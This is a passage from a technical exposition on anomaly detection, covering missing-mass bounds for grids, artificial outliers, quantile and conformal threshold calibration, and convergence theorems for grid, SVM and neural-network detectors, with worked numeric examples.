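Alan Turing worked on this problem while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War. The German navy's operators chose three-letter sequences from a book, and he wanted to know how likely the next sequence was to be a repeat. The method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the missing mass as n₁/n, where n₁ is the number of categories that occur exactly once in the sample. For a grid, n₁ is the number of cells with a single training point. Removing that point would leave its cell empty, so n₁/n is the share of training points that the grid would miss if the designer removed each one in turn and tested it as a new input.

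The estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n, but it can be too low for a particular sample. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − η,

missing mass ≤ n₁/n + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/η)/n).

The bound holds for every distribution and any number of measurements. The dimension affects it only through n₁, which the designer can count. In the ten-dimensional cube, about 3,300 of the 10,000 training points would be alone in their cells, a sign that the grid is too fine.

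With n = 10,000 and η = 0.05, the second term is about 9.2%, so the bound cannot guarantee a false-positive rate below 5% even if no training point is alone in its cell. The second term falls to 5% only when n reaches about 34,000, and that still leaves no room for the first term.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a later result, from McAllester and Ortiz and from Berend and Kontorovich, that the missing mass exceeds its expected value by ε or more with probability at most exp(−ε²n). If the designer combines this with McAllester and Schapire's bound on how far n₁/n can fall below its own expected value, the guarantee for n₁ = 0 improves from 9.2% to about 4.6%. This is just within a 5% tolerance, but it leaves almost none of that tolerance for the threshold.

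A designer with normal data to spare can get a much tighter bound on the missing mass by checking the grid on points not used to build it. If none of 1,000 held-out normal inputs falls in an empty cell, the missing mass is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The general bounds are looser because they use the same points to build the grid and to test it.

Balls around training points also leave normal inputs uncovered, and their missing mass can be much harder to estimate. Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, gives an example with a very large number of possible points, all at distance 1 from a central point and about 1.41 from one another. A ball of radius 1.2 around an outer point contains no other outer point, but a ball of the same radius around the centre contains them all. If the centre has a 0.69% chance of appearing on each draw, a sample of 100 has an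 even chance of including it. The missing mass is zero if the sample includes the centre and almost 100% if it does not, in which case the designer cannot tell that the centre exists.

Maurer proves that the estimate works for balls when the dimension is fixed, but the sample size it needs may grow exponentially with the dimension. Fewer samples should be enough if the data lie on a low-dimensional manifold, because the required sample size depends on how many training points can fit inside one ball while staying more than a radius apart. That number is at most five in a plane, but the general limit in D dimensions is 3^D.

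### Choosing the cell size

El-Yaniv and Nisenson suggest using the smallest g for which n₁ is at most some number t. If every training point comes from the target distribution, they set t = 0, so that no point is alone in its cell. If the data may contain noise, they suggest a larger value such as log n, which is about 9 for 10,000 points. They describe the best balance between the missing mass and the outliers beyond the support as an open question.

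With t = 0, a single isolated point can determine the cell width for the whole grid. For 10,000 readings from the bell-curve sensor, the standard formula gives cells 0.046 wide. The two highest readings are typically about 0.2 apart, so the cells must be much wider for one cell to hold both. If a fault adds a reading of 40, the cells have to be about 36 wide before that reading shares one with a normal reading, and one or two cells then cover all the data. With t = 9, the faulty reading can stay alone in its cell. That cell counts as occupied, but the many artificial outliers there should give it a low score.

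Choosing g this way also weakens the guarantee, because McAllester and Schapire's bound holds only for a grid fixed in advance. A designer who tries 20 cell sizes and picks one by its n₁ can divide η by 20 to allow for the search. That raises the second term from 9.2% to 12.1%.

Another option is to drop occupied cells that contain few training points from the grid. El-Yaniv and Nisenson take this from Cuevas and Fraiman's work on estimating supports and recommend it when p is smooth and its support is bounded. As printed, the rule keeps cells with more than nα training points, where α can be the square root of g. In the one-dimensional example with p(x) = 2x and n = 10,000, g is 0.046 and α is 0.215, so the rule would keep only cells with more than 2,154 points. The fullest cell has fewer than 900, so the rule would drop every cell.

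The rule makes sense if α is a threshold on the estimated density, which is a cell's count divided by n·g^d. The designer then keeps cells with more than about 100 points. This removes roughly the two lowest cells, which cover inputs below 0.09 and hold just under 1% of normal inputs. A 5% rule rejects everything below 0.224 anyway, so the pruning does no harm here. If the tolerance were 0.5%, the pruning alone would exceed it.

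### Artificial outliers that are not uniform

El-Yaniv and Nisenson point out that the artificial outliers need not be uniformly distributed. They call a distribution of outliers lenient if low-density areas contain more outliers per normal input than high-density areas do, so that rejecting them loses fewer normal inputs for each outlier rejected. This means the score p/u must be lower throughout the region that the rule should reject than it is elsewhere. The order of points within either region does not matter.

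For p(x) = 2x, the density u(x) = 2(1−x) is lenient. The ratio p/u is x/(1−x), which rises with x, so the 5% rule still rejects inputs below 0.224. A density proportional to the square root of p is also lenient, even though it puts more outliers where real points are more common, because u rises more slowly than p. A density that rises at least as fast as p, like the earlier 3x², is not lenient.

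*Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones* (Steinbuss and Böhm, 2020) surveys many other ways to generate artificial outliers. The lenient condition helps predict what a classifier will learn from those outliers.

| How the designer makes the outliers | What the ideal score ranks |
|---|---|
| Evenly across a box or sphere | Density, but few outliers land near the data in many dimensions |
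| From an inverted histogram, with more outliers where real points are fewer | Density, as far as the histogram is accurate |
| By combining values from different real points | How unusual the combination of values is |
| From a density fitted to the real points | Errors in the fitted density, until the designer multiplies the odds by it |
| More than three standard deviations from the mean in every measurement | Nothing among typical inputs, where no outliers fall |
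| By pushing real points just past the edge of the data | Mainly inside against outside, not common against rare |

One method in the survey makes outliers by adding random noise to real points. The noise setting runs from 0, which copies the real points, to 1, which spreads the outliers evenly across the box. At 0 the ideal score is the same everywhere, so the reference is useless. Small amounts of noise produce a smoothed copy of p, as the balls do before thinning. The survey reports 0.1 as a good setting, particularly with many measurements, so a designer who uses it has to weigh keeping outliers near the data against keeping the reference lenient.

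Other methods train a generator to produce the outliers. Some use a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces artificial points and the other is trained to tell them from real ones. The designer penalises the generator for placing points where real ones are dense. The density of the generated points has no formula, so the designer cannot calculate u to check that the outliers are lenient or to convert the score back into a density.

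## Setting the threshold from a quantile of the scores

The designer sets the cutoff at the δ-quantile of the real points' scores, where δ is the tolerance. For a tolerance of 5% and 1,000 scores, the cutoff is about the 50th-lowest score. New normal inputs should then score below the cutoff about 5% of the time, but ties between scores can change this rate, and so can setting the cutoff with the same points used to train the classifier.

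### Choosing between the 50th and 51st scores

Suppose for now that no two scores are equal and that the 1,000 real points were not used in training. The score of a new normal input is then equally likely to land in any of 1,001 places among their sorted scores: below all of them, between two neighbours, or above all of them. Fifty of these places lie below the 50th score, so a cutoff there rejects a new normal input with probability 50/1,001, or 4.995%. A cutoff at the 51st score rejects it with probability 5.095%.

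El-Yaniv and Nisenson get exactly 5% on average by choosing between the two scores at random. They use an estimator that Uhlmann introduced in 1963:

1. The designer calculates (n+1)δ, which here is 1,001 × 0.05 = 50.05.
2. The whole part of the result, 50, points to the 50th score and the one after it.
3. The fractional part, 0.05, is the probability of using the 51st score. The designer uses the 50th with the remaining probability, 0.95.

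The random choice hardly matters with 1,000 points, but it does with 50. There (n+1)δ is 2.55, so always cutting at the second-lowest score would reject 3.9% of normal inputs on average, and always cutting at the third-lowest would reject 5.9%. Using the third-lowest 55% of the time and the second-lowest otherwise gives 5%. With fewer than 19 points, even the lowest score is too high a cutoff for a 5% tolerance. El-Yaniv and Nisenson use it anyway, which with ten points rejects 9.1% of normal inputs on average.

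Zieliński (2004) proves in *Optimal Quantile Estimators* that Uhlmann's estimator has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator that picks a single value from the sample. He measures its error by the share of the distribution below the estimate, because this error behaves the same way for every continuous distribution. Error in the units of the score has no limit that holds for every continuous distribution. However large an error one names, Zieliński constructs a distribution for which the average of a sample's two middle values typically misses the true median by more. This is also why he picks one value from the sample instead of averaging neighbouring ones.

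An average of 5% does not mean that every designer gets 5%. The false-positive rate that a particular designer ends up with depends on which 1,000 points the sample happened to contain. Its variance is

f(1−f)/((n+1)(n+2)) + δ(1−δ)/(n+2),

where f is the fractional part from step 3. For 1,000 points and a 5% tolerance, the standard deviation is 0.69 percentage points.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the full distribution of this realised rate. If the designer sets the threshold at the k-th lowest of n scores, the rate follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. With the threshold at the 50th lowest of 1,000 scores, nine designers in ten would get a rate between 3.9% and 6.2%, and nearly half would get a rate above 5%.

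A designer who wants 95% confidence of staying within the tolerance can cut at the 39th score, which rejects 3.9% of normal inputs on average. Stricter tolerances need larger samples for the same confidence. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) points out that 150 normal images are too few for 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 1%. Even with the cutoff at the most unusual of the 150 scores, the actual rate has a 22% chance (0.99^150) of exceeding 1%. Reaching 95% confidence requires at least 299 images.

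### Ties where the density is flat

Suppose that 93% of normal inputs fall evenly between 0 and 1 and the other 7% fall evenly between 1 and 3. The density is 0.93 in the lower range and 0.035 in the upper one. All inputs between 1 and 3 have the same density and therefore the same ideal score, so the designer can only reject all or none of them, and no cutoff rejects exactly 5% of normal inputs.

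El-Yaniv and Nisenson say that such a distribution has a δ-jump. Much of the earlier work assumed that the density has no flat regions, but El-Yaniv and Nisenson allow them and aim to accept the whole tied group. In the example, the ideal rule therefore rejects no normal inputs. It could use up the tolerance by rejecting some fixed part of the range from 1 to 3, but the choice of part would be arbitrary because the scores there are tied. Trained classifiers also produce ties of their own. A decision tree, for instance, gives the same score to every input that reaches the same leaf.

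To detect a tied group, El-Yaniv and Nisenson estimate two thresholds with Uhlmann's quantile estimator. The lower threshold is the quantile at δ minus a safety margin chosen by the designer, and the upper threshold is the quantile at δ plus that margin. The estimator assumes that scores do not tie, so the designer first adds a tiny random number to each real point's score.

The complete rule has three cases:

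1. If the input is in an empty cell of the grid, the system rejects it.
2. If the input is in an occupied cell and the lower threshold is below the upper one, the system rejects the input when its score is less than or equal to the lower threshold.
3. If the input is in an occupied cell and the two thresholds are equal, the system rejects the input only when its score is strictly less than that value.

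The lower threshold is always the cutoff, and the upper one only determines what happens to inputs that score exactly at the cutoff. With a million real points in the example and a margin of one percentage point, the thresholds estimate the 4% and 6% quantiles. Both fall in the tied group, which covers the lowest 7% of scores. If the two thresholds are equal, case 3 applies and the system accepts the group.

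But the added noise can make the thresholds differ. It gives each tied point a slightly different score, so the 4% quantile is slightly lower than the 6% quantile and case 2 applies. The 4% quantile is four sevenths of the way up the tied group, where the noise is slightly positive. The cutoff is therefore just above the tied score, and the system rejects all 7%. El-Yaniv and Nisenson recognise that the false-positive rate can overshoot like this in finite samples, and suggest lowering the cutoff by more than the typical size of the noise, which puts it back below the tied score.

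Their example of a suitable noise level has a standard deviation of e^(−2n), or about 10^(−869) for n = 1,000 points. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers that small to zero, so the tied scores stay tied and the thresholds are equal, just as they would be without the noise.

Case 2 can reject more normal inputs than the tolerance allows, even without noise. If the tied group held 5.5% of normal inputs instead of 7%, the 4% quantile would be the tied score and the 6% quantile would be higher. The system would then reject the whole group and exceed the tolerance by half a percentage point. Apart from sampling error, the excess cannot be larger than the margin, so it disappears as the margin shrinks. A designer who cannot allow any excess can use the strict inequality in every case.

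The procedure adds little to the training time. If training the classifier on n points takes time C(n), the whole procedure takes time of order C(n) + n. To stay within this bound, the program has to select the two scores it needs without sorting the full list, because sorting would take time of order n log n.

### How large a margin

El-Yaniv and Nisenson suggest a margin of n^(−1/3) as an example. For a tolerance of 5%, the table compares this margin with the standard deviation of the realised rate.

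| Real points (n) | Margin | Target for the lower threshold | Standard deviation of the realised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | below zero | 0.69% |
| 8,000 | 5% | 0% | 0.24% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 0.36% | 0.22% |
| 100,000 | 2.2% | 2.8% | 0.07% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 4% | 0.02% |

The suggested margin is usable only when n exceeds 8,000, because otherwise the lower target is not positive. With 10,000 points, the margin is about 21 times the standard deviation, which leaves most of the tolerance unused. In the earlier example with density p(x) = 2x, the rule would reject inputs below 0.06 instead of 0.224. A tolerance of 1% would require more than a million points.

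In theory, any margin works if it shrinks to zero more slowly than 1/√n, the rate at which the standard deviation shrinks. With enough points, the two thresholds then reliably fall on either side of the true δ-quantile. A margin of one tenth of n^(−1/3) also meets this condition. With 1,000 points, it equals one percentage point and gives a lower target of 4%, so the cut falls at about the 40th score. The realised rate then has about a 6% chance of exceeding 5%, if the classifier did not train on the points being scored. The designer also has to lower the target further to leave room for normal inputs that fall in empty cells.

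### Why training points make poor calibration points

El-Yaniv and Nisenson's algorithm sets the threshold from the scores of the same real points that trained the classifier. Training pushes up the scores of those particular points. New normal inputs do not get this boost, so more than 5% of them score below the 5% quantile of the training scores.

A threshold set from the training scores can reject many more new normal inputs than training points, as happens with a nearest-neighbour classifier. This classifier gives an input a score of 1 if the closest training point is real and 0 if it is artificial. Every real training point is its own nearest neighbour and scores 1, so the threshold is 1 and the rule rejects none of them. In the example where p(x) = 2x, with one uniform artificial outlier per real point, the closest training point to a new input at x is artificial with probability of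 about 1/(2x+1). This probability averages 45% over the normal inputs, so the rule rejects 45% of new ones.

The remedy is to hold some real points out of training and set the threshold using only their scores. El-Yaniv and Nisenson mention a validation set as an option. With 10,000 real points, the designer might train on 9,000 and calibrate on 1,000. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, about 45% of the held-out scores would be 0, so the 5% quantile would be 0 and a strict cutoff would reject nothing. The rule would no longer reject too many normal inputs, and the designer would see that this classifier's scores are too coarse for a 5% tolerance.

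The designer should build the grid from the training points alone, and can then give any held-out point in an empty cell a score lower than all the others. The quantile then covers rejections by both the grid and the classifier. If 30 of the 1,000 held-out points are in empty cells, a cutoff at the 50th-lowest score leaves about 20 for the classifier to reject.

After calibration, the scoring function must not change. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, list five common detectors that cannot be calibrated this way because their scores do not come from a fixed function after training. The designer also needs separate normal data to check the rejection rate, since a percentile cutoff rejects the intended share of the calibration points by construction. *DANTE* (2026) makes this point about a search for unusual signals in data from the LIGO gravitational-wave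 detectors. Its cutoff was the 99th percentile of the scores of 150,000 ordinary segments, so 1% of that sample scored above it, but this does not by itself establish the rate on new data.

Holding points out leaves fewer for training, which can matter when data are scarce. With cross-validation, the designer splits the real points into, say, ten parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the other nine. This uses every point for both training and calibration, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that it loses the exact guarantee of a single split. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) describes a related scheme for a detector whose threshold would have been biased if set on its own training data. The detector's measured false-positive rate matched the intended 5%.

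Too few calibration points can also produce a false-positive rate that the designer didn't choose. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), a study of intrusion detectors, reports that a cutoff at the most unusual of N validation scores gives an average false-positive rate of 1/(N+1), so the size of the validation set determines the rate. In one case, using only a sample of a day's validation data raised the median number of false positives from 2 to 464, even though the detector and its test scores stayed the same.

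### Conformal p-values

Conformal calibration expresses the same comparison with held-out points as a p-value for each new input. The p-value is small when few calibration points look as unusual as the new input does. Bates and colleagues define it as

p-value = (1 + number of calibration points that score no higher than the new input) / (n+1).

The system rejects an input if its p-value is at most δ. With 1,000 calibration points and a tolerance of δ = 5%, it rejects the input if at most 49 of those points score no higher than it does. This is equivalent to rejecting inputs that score strictly below the 50th-lowest calibration score, so without ties the average false-positive rate is 50/1,001, as before.

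The formula handles ties without added noise or a second threshold. In the example where 7% of normal inputs share the lowest score, an input from that group ties with about 70 calibration points and gets a p-value of about 7%, so the system accepts it. *When Identical Rows Disagree* (2026) confirms that this way of counting keeps the false-positive rate within the tolerance when scores tie. With fewer than 19 calibration points, the p-value can never be as low as 5%, so the system rejects nothing, whereas El-Yaniv and Nisenson's fallback rejects too much.

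The threshold guarantees a false-positive rate of at most δ on average, over both the choice of calibration points and the new normal input. This holds for any scoring function and any sample size, provided the calibration points and the new normal input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from the target distribution are exchangeable.

Bates and colleagues consider a guarantee on the average false-positive rate too weak for a company that buys one expensive data set and relies on it for years. They adjust the p-values so that, with a chosen confidence, the false-positive rate for that data set stays within whatever tolerance the company picks. With 1,000 calibration points and 90% confidence, one of their adjustments raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038. The system therefore rejects fewer inputs, including fewer foreign ones.

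### When normal inputs change

Exchangeability fails when normal inputs change between calibration and use, as they often do. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) describes detectors that check short stretches of data from a particle-physics experiment. Its calibration and test data came from runs weeks apart, so it treats exchangeability as an assumption and tests it by counting false alarms on good test data. Dependence between points is also a problem. If 1,000 calibration images come from ten production batches and images within a batch are nearly alike, they may carry little more information than ten independent images.

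If the mix of normal inputs has changed but the meaning of "normal" has not, the designer can reweight the calibration points. A point from a region that is now twice as common counts twice. Hennhöfer and colleagues estimate these weights with a classifier that separates old inputs from new ones, the same density-ratio method that produces the rejection scores. Reweighting cannot help in regions where the calibration set has no points, and the exact guarantee no longer holds because the weights are estimates.

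*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) calibrated a detector on ordinary particle collisions from an energy range next to the one being searched. Ordinary collisions in the search range then received small p-values too often, so a cutoff would have rejected more of them than intended. Reweighting by an estimated density ratio corrected this.

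A designer can also watch for change while the system is running. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a running product that starts at 1 and multiply it by 0.5/√p for each new p-value p. A p-value of 0.5 multiplies the product by 0.71 and a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, so three in a row at 0.01 raise it from 1 to 125. If nothing has changed, the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. This bound requires each p-value to be valid given the earlier ones, and they present their own run with a fixed calibration set only as an illustration.

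### A correct rate from a useless score

The conformal guarantee does not constrain which inputs the system rejects. If the score is a random number independent of the input, calibration still gives an average false-positive rate of 5%, but the system catches only 5% of foreign inputs. The average false-positive rate is also 5% if the score ranks inputs backwards, so that the rule rejects the most common normal inputs.

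Limiting the miss rate requires further assumptions. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a bound on the false-positive rate of a filter for unsafe prompts to language models, using held-out safe prompts. The paper notes that this bound alone limits neither the error in the threshold nor the share of unsafe prompts that get through. To limit the threshold error, the proof assumes that enough safe prompts score near the true threshold, so that a small error in the share of safe prompts rejected causes only a small error in the threshold.

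A 5% false-positive rate can also mean that most alarms are false. If the login monitor turns away about 500 genuine logins a day and there are 10 intrusions a day, about 98% of its alarms are false even if it catches every intrusion. For systems that judge inputs in batches, Bates and colleagues study the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. For m inputs and a target share α, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. They prove that this keeps the average share of false alarms at or below α even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration points.

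They tested a variant of the procedure on seven benchmark data sets with a target of 20%, using an isolation forest, which scores points by how quickly random splits separate them from the rest. The average share of false alarms was at most 20.2% on every data set. The variant found 98% of the outliers in the Shuttle data, 68% in the credit-card fraud data, 18% in the mammography data and none in ALOI, which has 27 measurements per point.

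## What the convergence theorems prove and assume

Calibration controls how many normal inputs the rule rejects, but even a random score can be calibrated. A convergence theorem addresses the harder question of whether the rejection region approaches the true low-density region as the amount of data grows. El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove such a theorem for their grid method, Steinwart and colleagues for support vector machines, and Zhou and colleagues for neural networks. A designer with a finite data set cannot use any of these theorems to determine how far the rejection region is from the true one.

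### The limit of the grid method

Let v be the density level such that a normal input X has p(X) ≤ v with probability δ. El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that, as the number of training points n goes to infinity, their rule converges to one that rejects x exactly when p(x) ≤ v, except perhaps on a set of zero volume. In the earlier example, where p(x) = 2x and the tolerance is 5%, v is 0.447 and the limiting rule rejects inputs below 0.224. If the density is flat at v, the limiting rule rejects only inputs with p(x) < v.

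The proof has two parts. Theorem 37 concerns an ideal classifier, which has the lowest possible expected loss and whose δ-quantile is known exactly. Theorem 40 extends the result to the rule that the designer computes from data. The argument runs as follows:

1. The ideal score at x depends only on the ratio p(x)/u(x), where u is the density of the artificial outliers. It rises strictly with that ratio wherever p is positive.
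2. The density u has the same value in every occupied cell, so within those cells the score ranks inputs by p.
3. The missing mass goes to zero, so the occupied cells come to hold all of P. The δ-quantile of the ideal scores then corresponds to a density level that approaches v.
4. The learned scores and estimated thresholds approach the ideal ones, so the two rules agree in the limit.

### Which losses produce a ranking

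A training algorithm chooses scores that make a loss small. If φ is the loss function, a score of y costs φ(y) on a real point and φ(−y) on an artificial one. With equal classes, the average loss at x is

(p(x)·φ(y) + u(x)·φ(−y)) / (p(x) + u(x)).

Setting its derivative to zero gives φ′(−y)/φ′(y) = p(x)/u(x).

El-Yaniv and Nisenson require φ to be non-negative, differentiable and convex, with a downward slope at zero. It must also be strictly convex on the negative numbers, so that its slope keeps changing there. Unless y is zero, either y or −y is negative, so raising y makes φ flatter at y or steeper at −y. The left side of the equation therefore rises with y, so the score must be higher where the density ratio is higher.

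The table gives the ideal scores in the example where p(x) = 2x and u(x) = 1.

| Loss | Ideal score for ratio r | x = 0.1 | x = 0.4 | x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ln(1 + e^(−t)) | ln r | −1.61 | −0.22 | 0.59 |
| Exponential, e^(−t) | ½ ln r | −0.80 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Quadratic, (1 − t)² | (r − 1)/(r + 1) | −0.67 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − t) | −1 if r < 1, +1 if r > 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

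The hinge loss has the same slope at every t below 1, so it fails the strict-convexity condition. Lau and colleagues derive its ideal score, which is just the yes-or-no decision. The sign is correct, but all inputs below 0.5 tie at −1. These make up 25% of normal inputs, and a designer who can tolerate rejecting 5% of normal inputs has to reject either the whole tied group or none of it.

The loss can meet weaker conditions when the classifier only has to make yes-or-no decisions than when it has to rank inputs. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) restates the classic result that any convex loss with a negative slope at zero leads to the best decisions, provided the classifier can take any form. A designer who knows the density level ρ in advance can therefore use hinge loss. One who starts from a tolerated rejection rate for normal inputs can retrain with different weights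 until the classifier meets that rate. Nisenson's 2010 thesis gives a method for yes-or-no classifiers that multiplies the running time by a factor of order log n.

More data cannot turn the ideal hinge score into a ranking. *Mitigating Convergence Collapse in Fixed-Target Anomaly Detectors via Kernel-Anchored Locality Regularization* (2026) proves a similar failure for detectors that score an input by how far a network's output is from a fixed target. For some of these detectors, the best possible network matches the target as closely on anomalies as on normal inputs, so after perfect training the score no longer separates them. The paper distinguishes this from overfitting, which more data can reduce.

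Trained networks do not reach the ideal score, however, and their hinge scores can still rank inputs. Zhou and colleagues measured the ranking by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Random guessing scores the share of attacks in the test, which was 0.197 for probing attacks. On these attacks, a network trained with hinge loss scored 0.937, while one trained with logistic loss, which meets El-Yaniv and Nisenson's conditions, scored 0.735. Zhou and colleagues suspect that how they chose the network's settings suited hinge loss better.

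### Whether the learned score reaches the ideal one

El-Yaniv and Nisenson state in one sentence that the learned score equals the ideal score at every x in the limit, because the classifier is consistent. But ordinary consistency concerns one fixed classification problem. In the grid method, the problem changes with n, because the cells shrink and the artificial outliers move. A classifier can converge on every fixed problem, yet too slowly to converge when the problem changes with n. Consistency also usually means that the average loss converges, which does not guarantee the right score at every point. This objection is an inference from the printed proof, and El-Yaniv and Nisenson do not discuss it.

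The artificial distribution also depends on the training points, which can distort the scores in sparse regions. Suppose cells in one region receive 0.1 training points on average and cells in a sparser region receive 0.01. Every occupied cell contains at least one point, so the occupied cells average about 1.05 points in the first region and 1.005 in the second. Each occupied cell receives about the same number of artificial outliers, so the ratio of real to artificial points is almost the same in both regions, although their densities differ tenfold.

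This distortion shrinks as each cell gets more points. But with ten measurements and the standard cell size, the average number of points in a cell grows only as n^(1/6), so raising it tenfold takes a million times as much data. A designer can avoid the distortion by building the grid from half of the real points and training on the other half. The grid would still change with n, so a complete proof would also need a bound on the classifier's error that holds for the whole sequence of problems these grids produce.

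El-Yaniv and Nisenson do correct a smaller mismatch between their theorem and the algorithm. The theorem treats each training point as equally likely to be real or artificial, whereas the algorithm uses exactly n real points and n artificial ones. For finite samples, they suggest randomising the number of artificial outliers, as if tossing a coin until it lands heads n times and adding one outlier for each tail. With 1,000 real points, this gives 1,000 outliers on average, with a standard deviation of about 45.

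The classifier must also be flexible enough to represent the ideal score. For the machine that idles at 30 degrees and runs at 70, a score that is linear in temperature cannot be lower at 50 than at both 30 and 70. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* proves that minimising a convex loss over linear classifiers can give almost arbitrarily wrong decisions even when some linear classifier would make the best ones.

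Even a complete proof of convergence would not establish how much data the designer needs. El-Yaniv and Nisenson calculate the effect of the threshold margin but add the classifier's convergence rate as an unknown term. They list the full rate among the most important open questions. The full rate may be faster than the classifier's because only ranking errors that move inputs across the cutoff change the rejection region.

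*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) shows that when a learner has only positive examples, consistency does not guarantee a sample size that suffices for all distributions. It constructs a very simple family of sets for which some learner eventually succeeds on every distribution, but no learner has such a sample size, even if the size may depend on the true set. The learner in this result must choose its answer from the family, so the result does not apply directly to the grid method.

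### Data without a density

El-Yaniv and Nisenson assume that P has a density, so it assigns no probability to any region of zero volume. Many data sets violate this assumption. If a monitor records a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, every reading lies on a line in the plane, and a line has no area. Artificial outliers drawn from the cells around the line almost never land on it, so the ideal probability of being real is 1 for every normal reading. The classifier can learn to reject readings off the line, but its ideal score cannot separate a rare temperature from a common one.

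Categorical data cause the same problem. A program may code the type of a network connection as a row of zeros with a single 1, so normal data never contain a value of 0.4. Zhou and colleagues drew artificial outliers only from valid codes. When they allowed fractional values instead, average precision on probing attacks fell from 0.937 to 0.811, perhaps because the network could identify artificial points by their impossible codes. But average precision on remote-access attacks rose from 0.389 to 0.442. Steinwart and colleagues' framework can handle such data if the designer confines the reference distribution to the valid codes.

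### From excess risk to region error

Region error goes to zero along with excess risk, the amount by which a classifier's risk exceeds the lowest achievable risk. To find out how fast, Steinwart and colleagues add a condition on the density near the cutoff. Let h be the density relative to the reference distribution and ρ the cutoff. The condition holds with exponent q if, for every small t, the region where h is within t of ρ has a reference volume of at most C·t^q, for some constant C. Then, for another constant c,

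region error ≤ c × (excess risk)^(q/(1+q)).

A larger q means less of the space has a density close to the cutoff. For h(x) = 2x and a cutoff of 0.447, the density is within t of the cutoff on an interval of length t, so q is 1. The table uses c = 1 for illustration.

| Density near the cutoff | q | Power of excess risk | Region error allowed by an excess risk of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off, as x³ does at zero | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.32 |
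| Crosses at a steady slope | 1 | 1/2 | 0.10 |
| Jumps past the cutoff | ∞ | 1 | 0.01 |

When q = 1, cutting the region error tenfold can require cutting the excess risk a hundredfold. This happens in the worked example because the excess risk grows with the square of the boundary's displacement.

The designer usually cannot calculate this bound, because q and c depend on the unknown density near the cutoff. The condition is still useful in theory because it is equivalent to the Tsybakov noise condition, which is standard in classification, so results on how fast classifiers learn also apply to level sets.

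### Consistency of support vector machines

Steinwart and colleagues also prove that a support vector machine trained on real points and artificial outliers converges to the true level set. The machine minimises hinge loss plus a complexity penalty weighted by λ. Hinge loss is adequate here because the designer fixes ρ in advance.

The result requires inputs from a closed and bounded region and a kernel that can approximate any continuous function, such as the Gaussian kernel. As n grows, the penalty λ must go to zero slowly enough that nλ² goes to infinity. For example, λ = n^(−1/4) works. In general, λ = n^(−1/2) shrinks too fast, but it is slow enough for a Gaussian kernel, which has a weaker requirement.

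The intended claim of Theorem 12 is that, for any ε above zero, the probability that the risk exceeds the minimum by more than ε goes to zero. The printed inequality is reversed, so the theorem as written has the probability of a risk near the minimum going to zero. The corollary that follows confirms the intended reading, because it concludes that the region error also goes to zero. The result holds for every target distribution with a density relative to the reference, provided the region where that density equals ρ has no volume, but it does not give a rate of convergence.

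Unlike the grid proof, this proof keeps the reference distribution fixed as n grows, so the classification problem stays the same. To avoid the difficulty of combining two separate samples, it pairs each real point with an artificial one and treats the pair as a single draw. The n pairs are then independent and identically distributed, so standard bounds apply.

### Rates for neural networks

Zhou and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in September 2024, proved a convergence rate for neural networks trained with hinge loss on normal data and artificial outliers. The rate depends on the smaller of the two sample sizes, n*, the number of measurements d, the exponent q and the smoothness α of the density. For α = 1, the density changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

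region error ≤ (n*)^(−αq/(d + α(q+2))).

With α = q = 1, the exponent is −1/(d+3). By this bound, halving the region error takes 32 times as much data with two measurements, about 8,200 times as much with ten, and about 5 × 10^36 times as much with 119. The underlying rate for excess risk matches the best any method can guarantee under the same smoothness and noise conditions, so the slowness comes from the difficulty of the problem rather than from a weakness of neural networks.

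Zhou and colleagues tested their method on NSL-KDD, a benchmark of network connections, and trained on 53,875 normal connections with 119 measurements each after coding. That sample is too small for the theorem to cover. The theorem requires the number that sets the network's size to be greater than e^d but no greater than n*, so with d = 119 it requires more than 10^51 training points. The theorem also concerns the network with the lowest training loss in its class, which ordinary training may not find. The first network Zhou and colleagues tried, with 27 layers, did no better than guessing, and they settled on three layers.

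When the test anomalies were also uniform artificial outliers, accuracy levelled off as the training sample grew, as the theorem would suggest. For two of the four types of real attack, accuracy fell with more training data. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the artificial outliers. Alternatively, the network may have been getting closer to its target. With equal classes, a cutoff of zero accepts every region where normal connections are denser than uniform outliers. If real attacks fall in those regions, a classifier closer to that target will accept more of them.

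They fixed the problem by raising the cutoff until the rule rejected 5% of held-out normal connections, which often put the cutoff well above zero. But the theorem covers only a cutoff of zero, and the ideal hinge score cannot rank inputs that score above zero. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the calibrated rule converges, although experiments support the rule.

The theorem's bound depends on the smaller sample, so the designer should generate at least as many artificial outliers as there are real points. Generating more does not improve the convergence rate. In the experiment, raising the number to 30 per real point lowered average precision on probing attacks from 0.937 to 0.733, a decline that the bound does not predict.

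### Adding known anomalies

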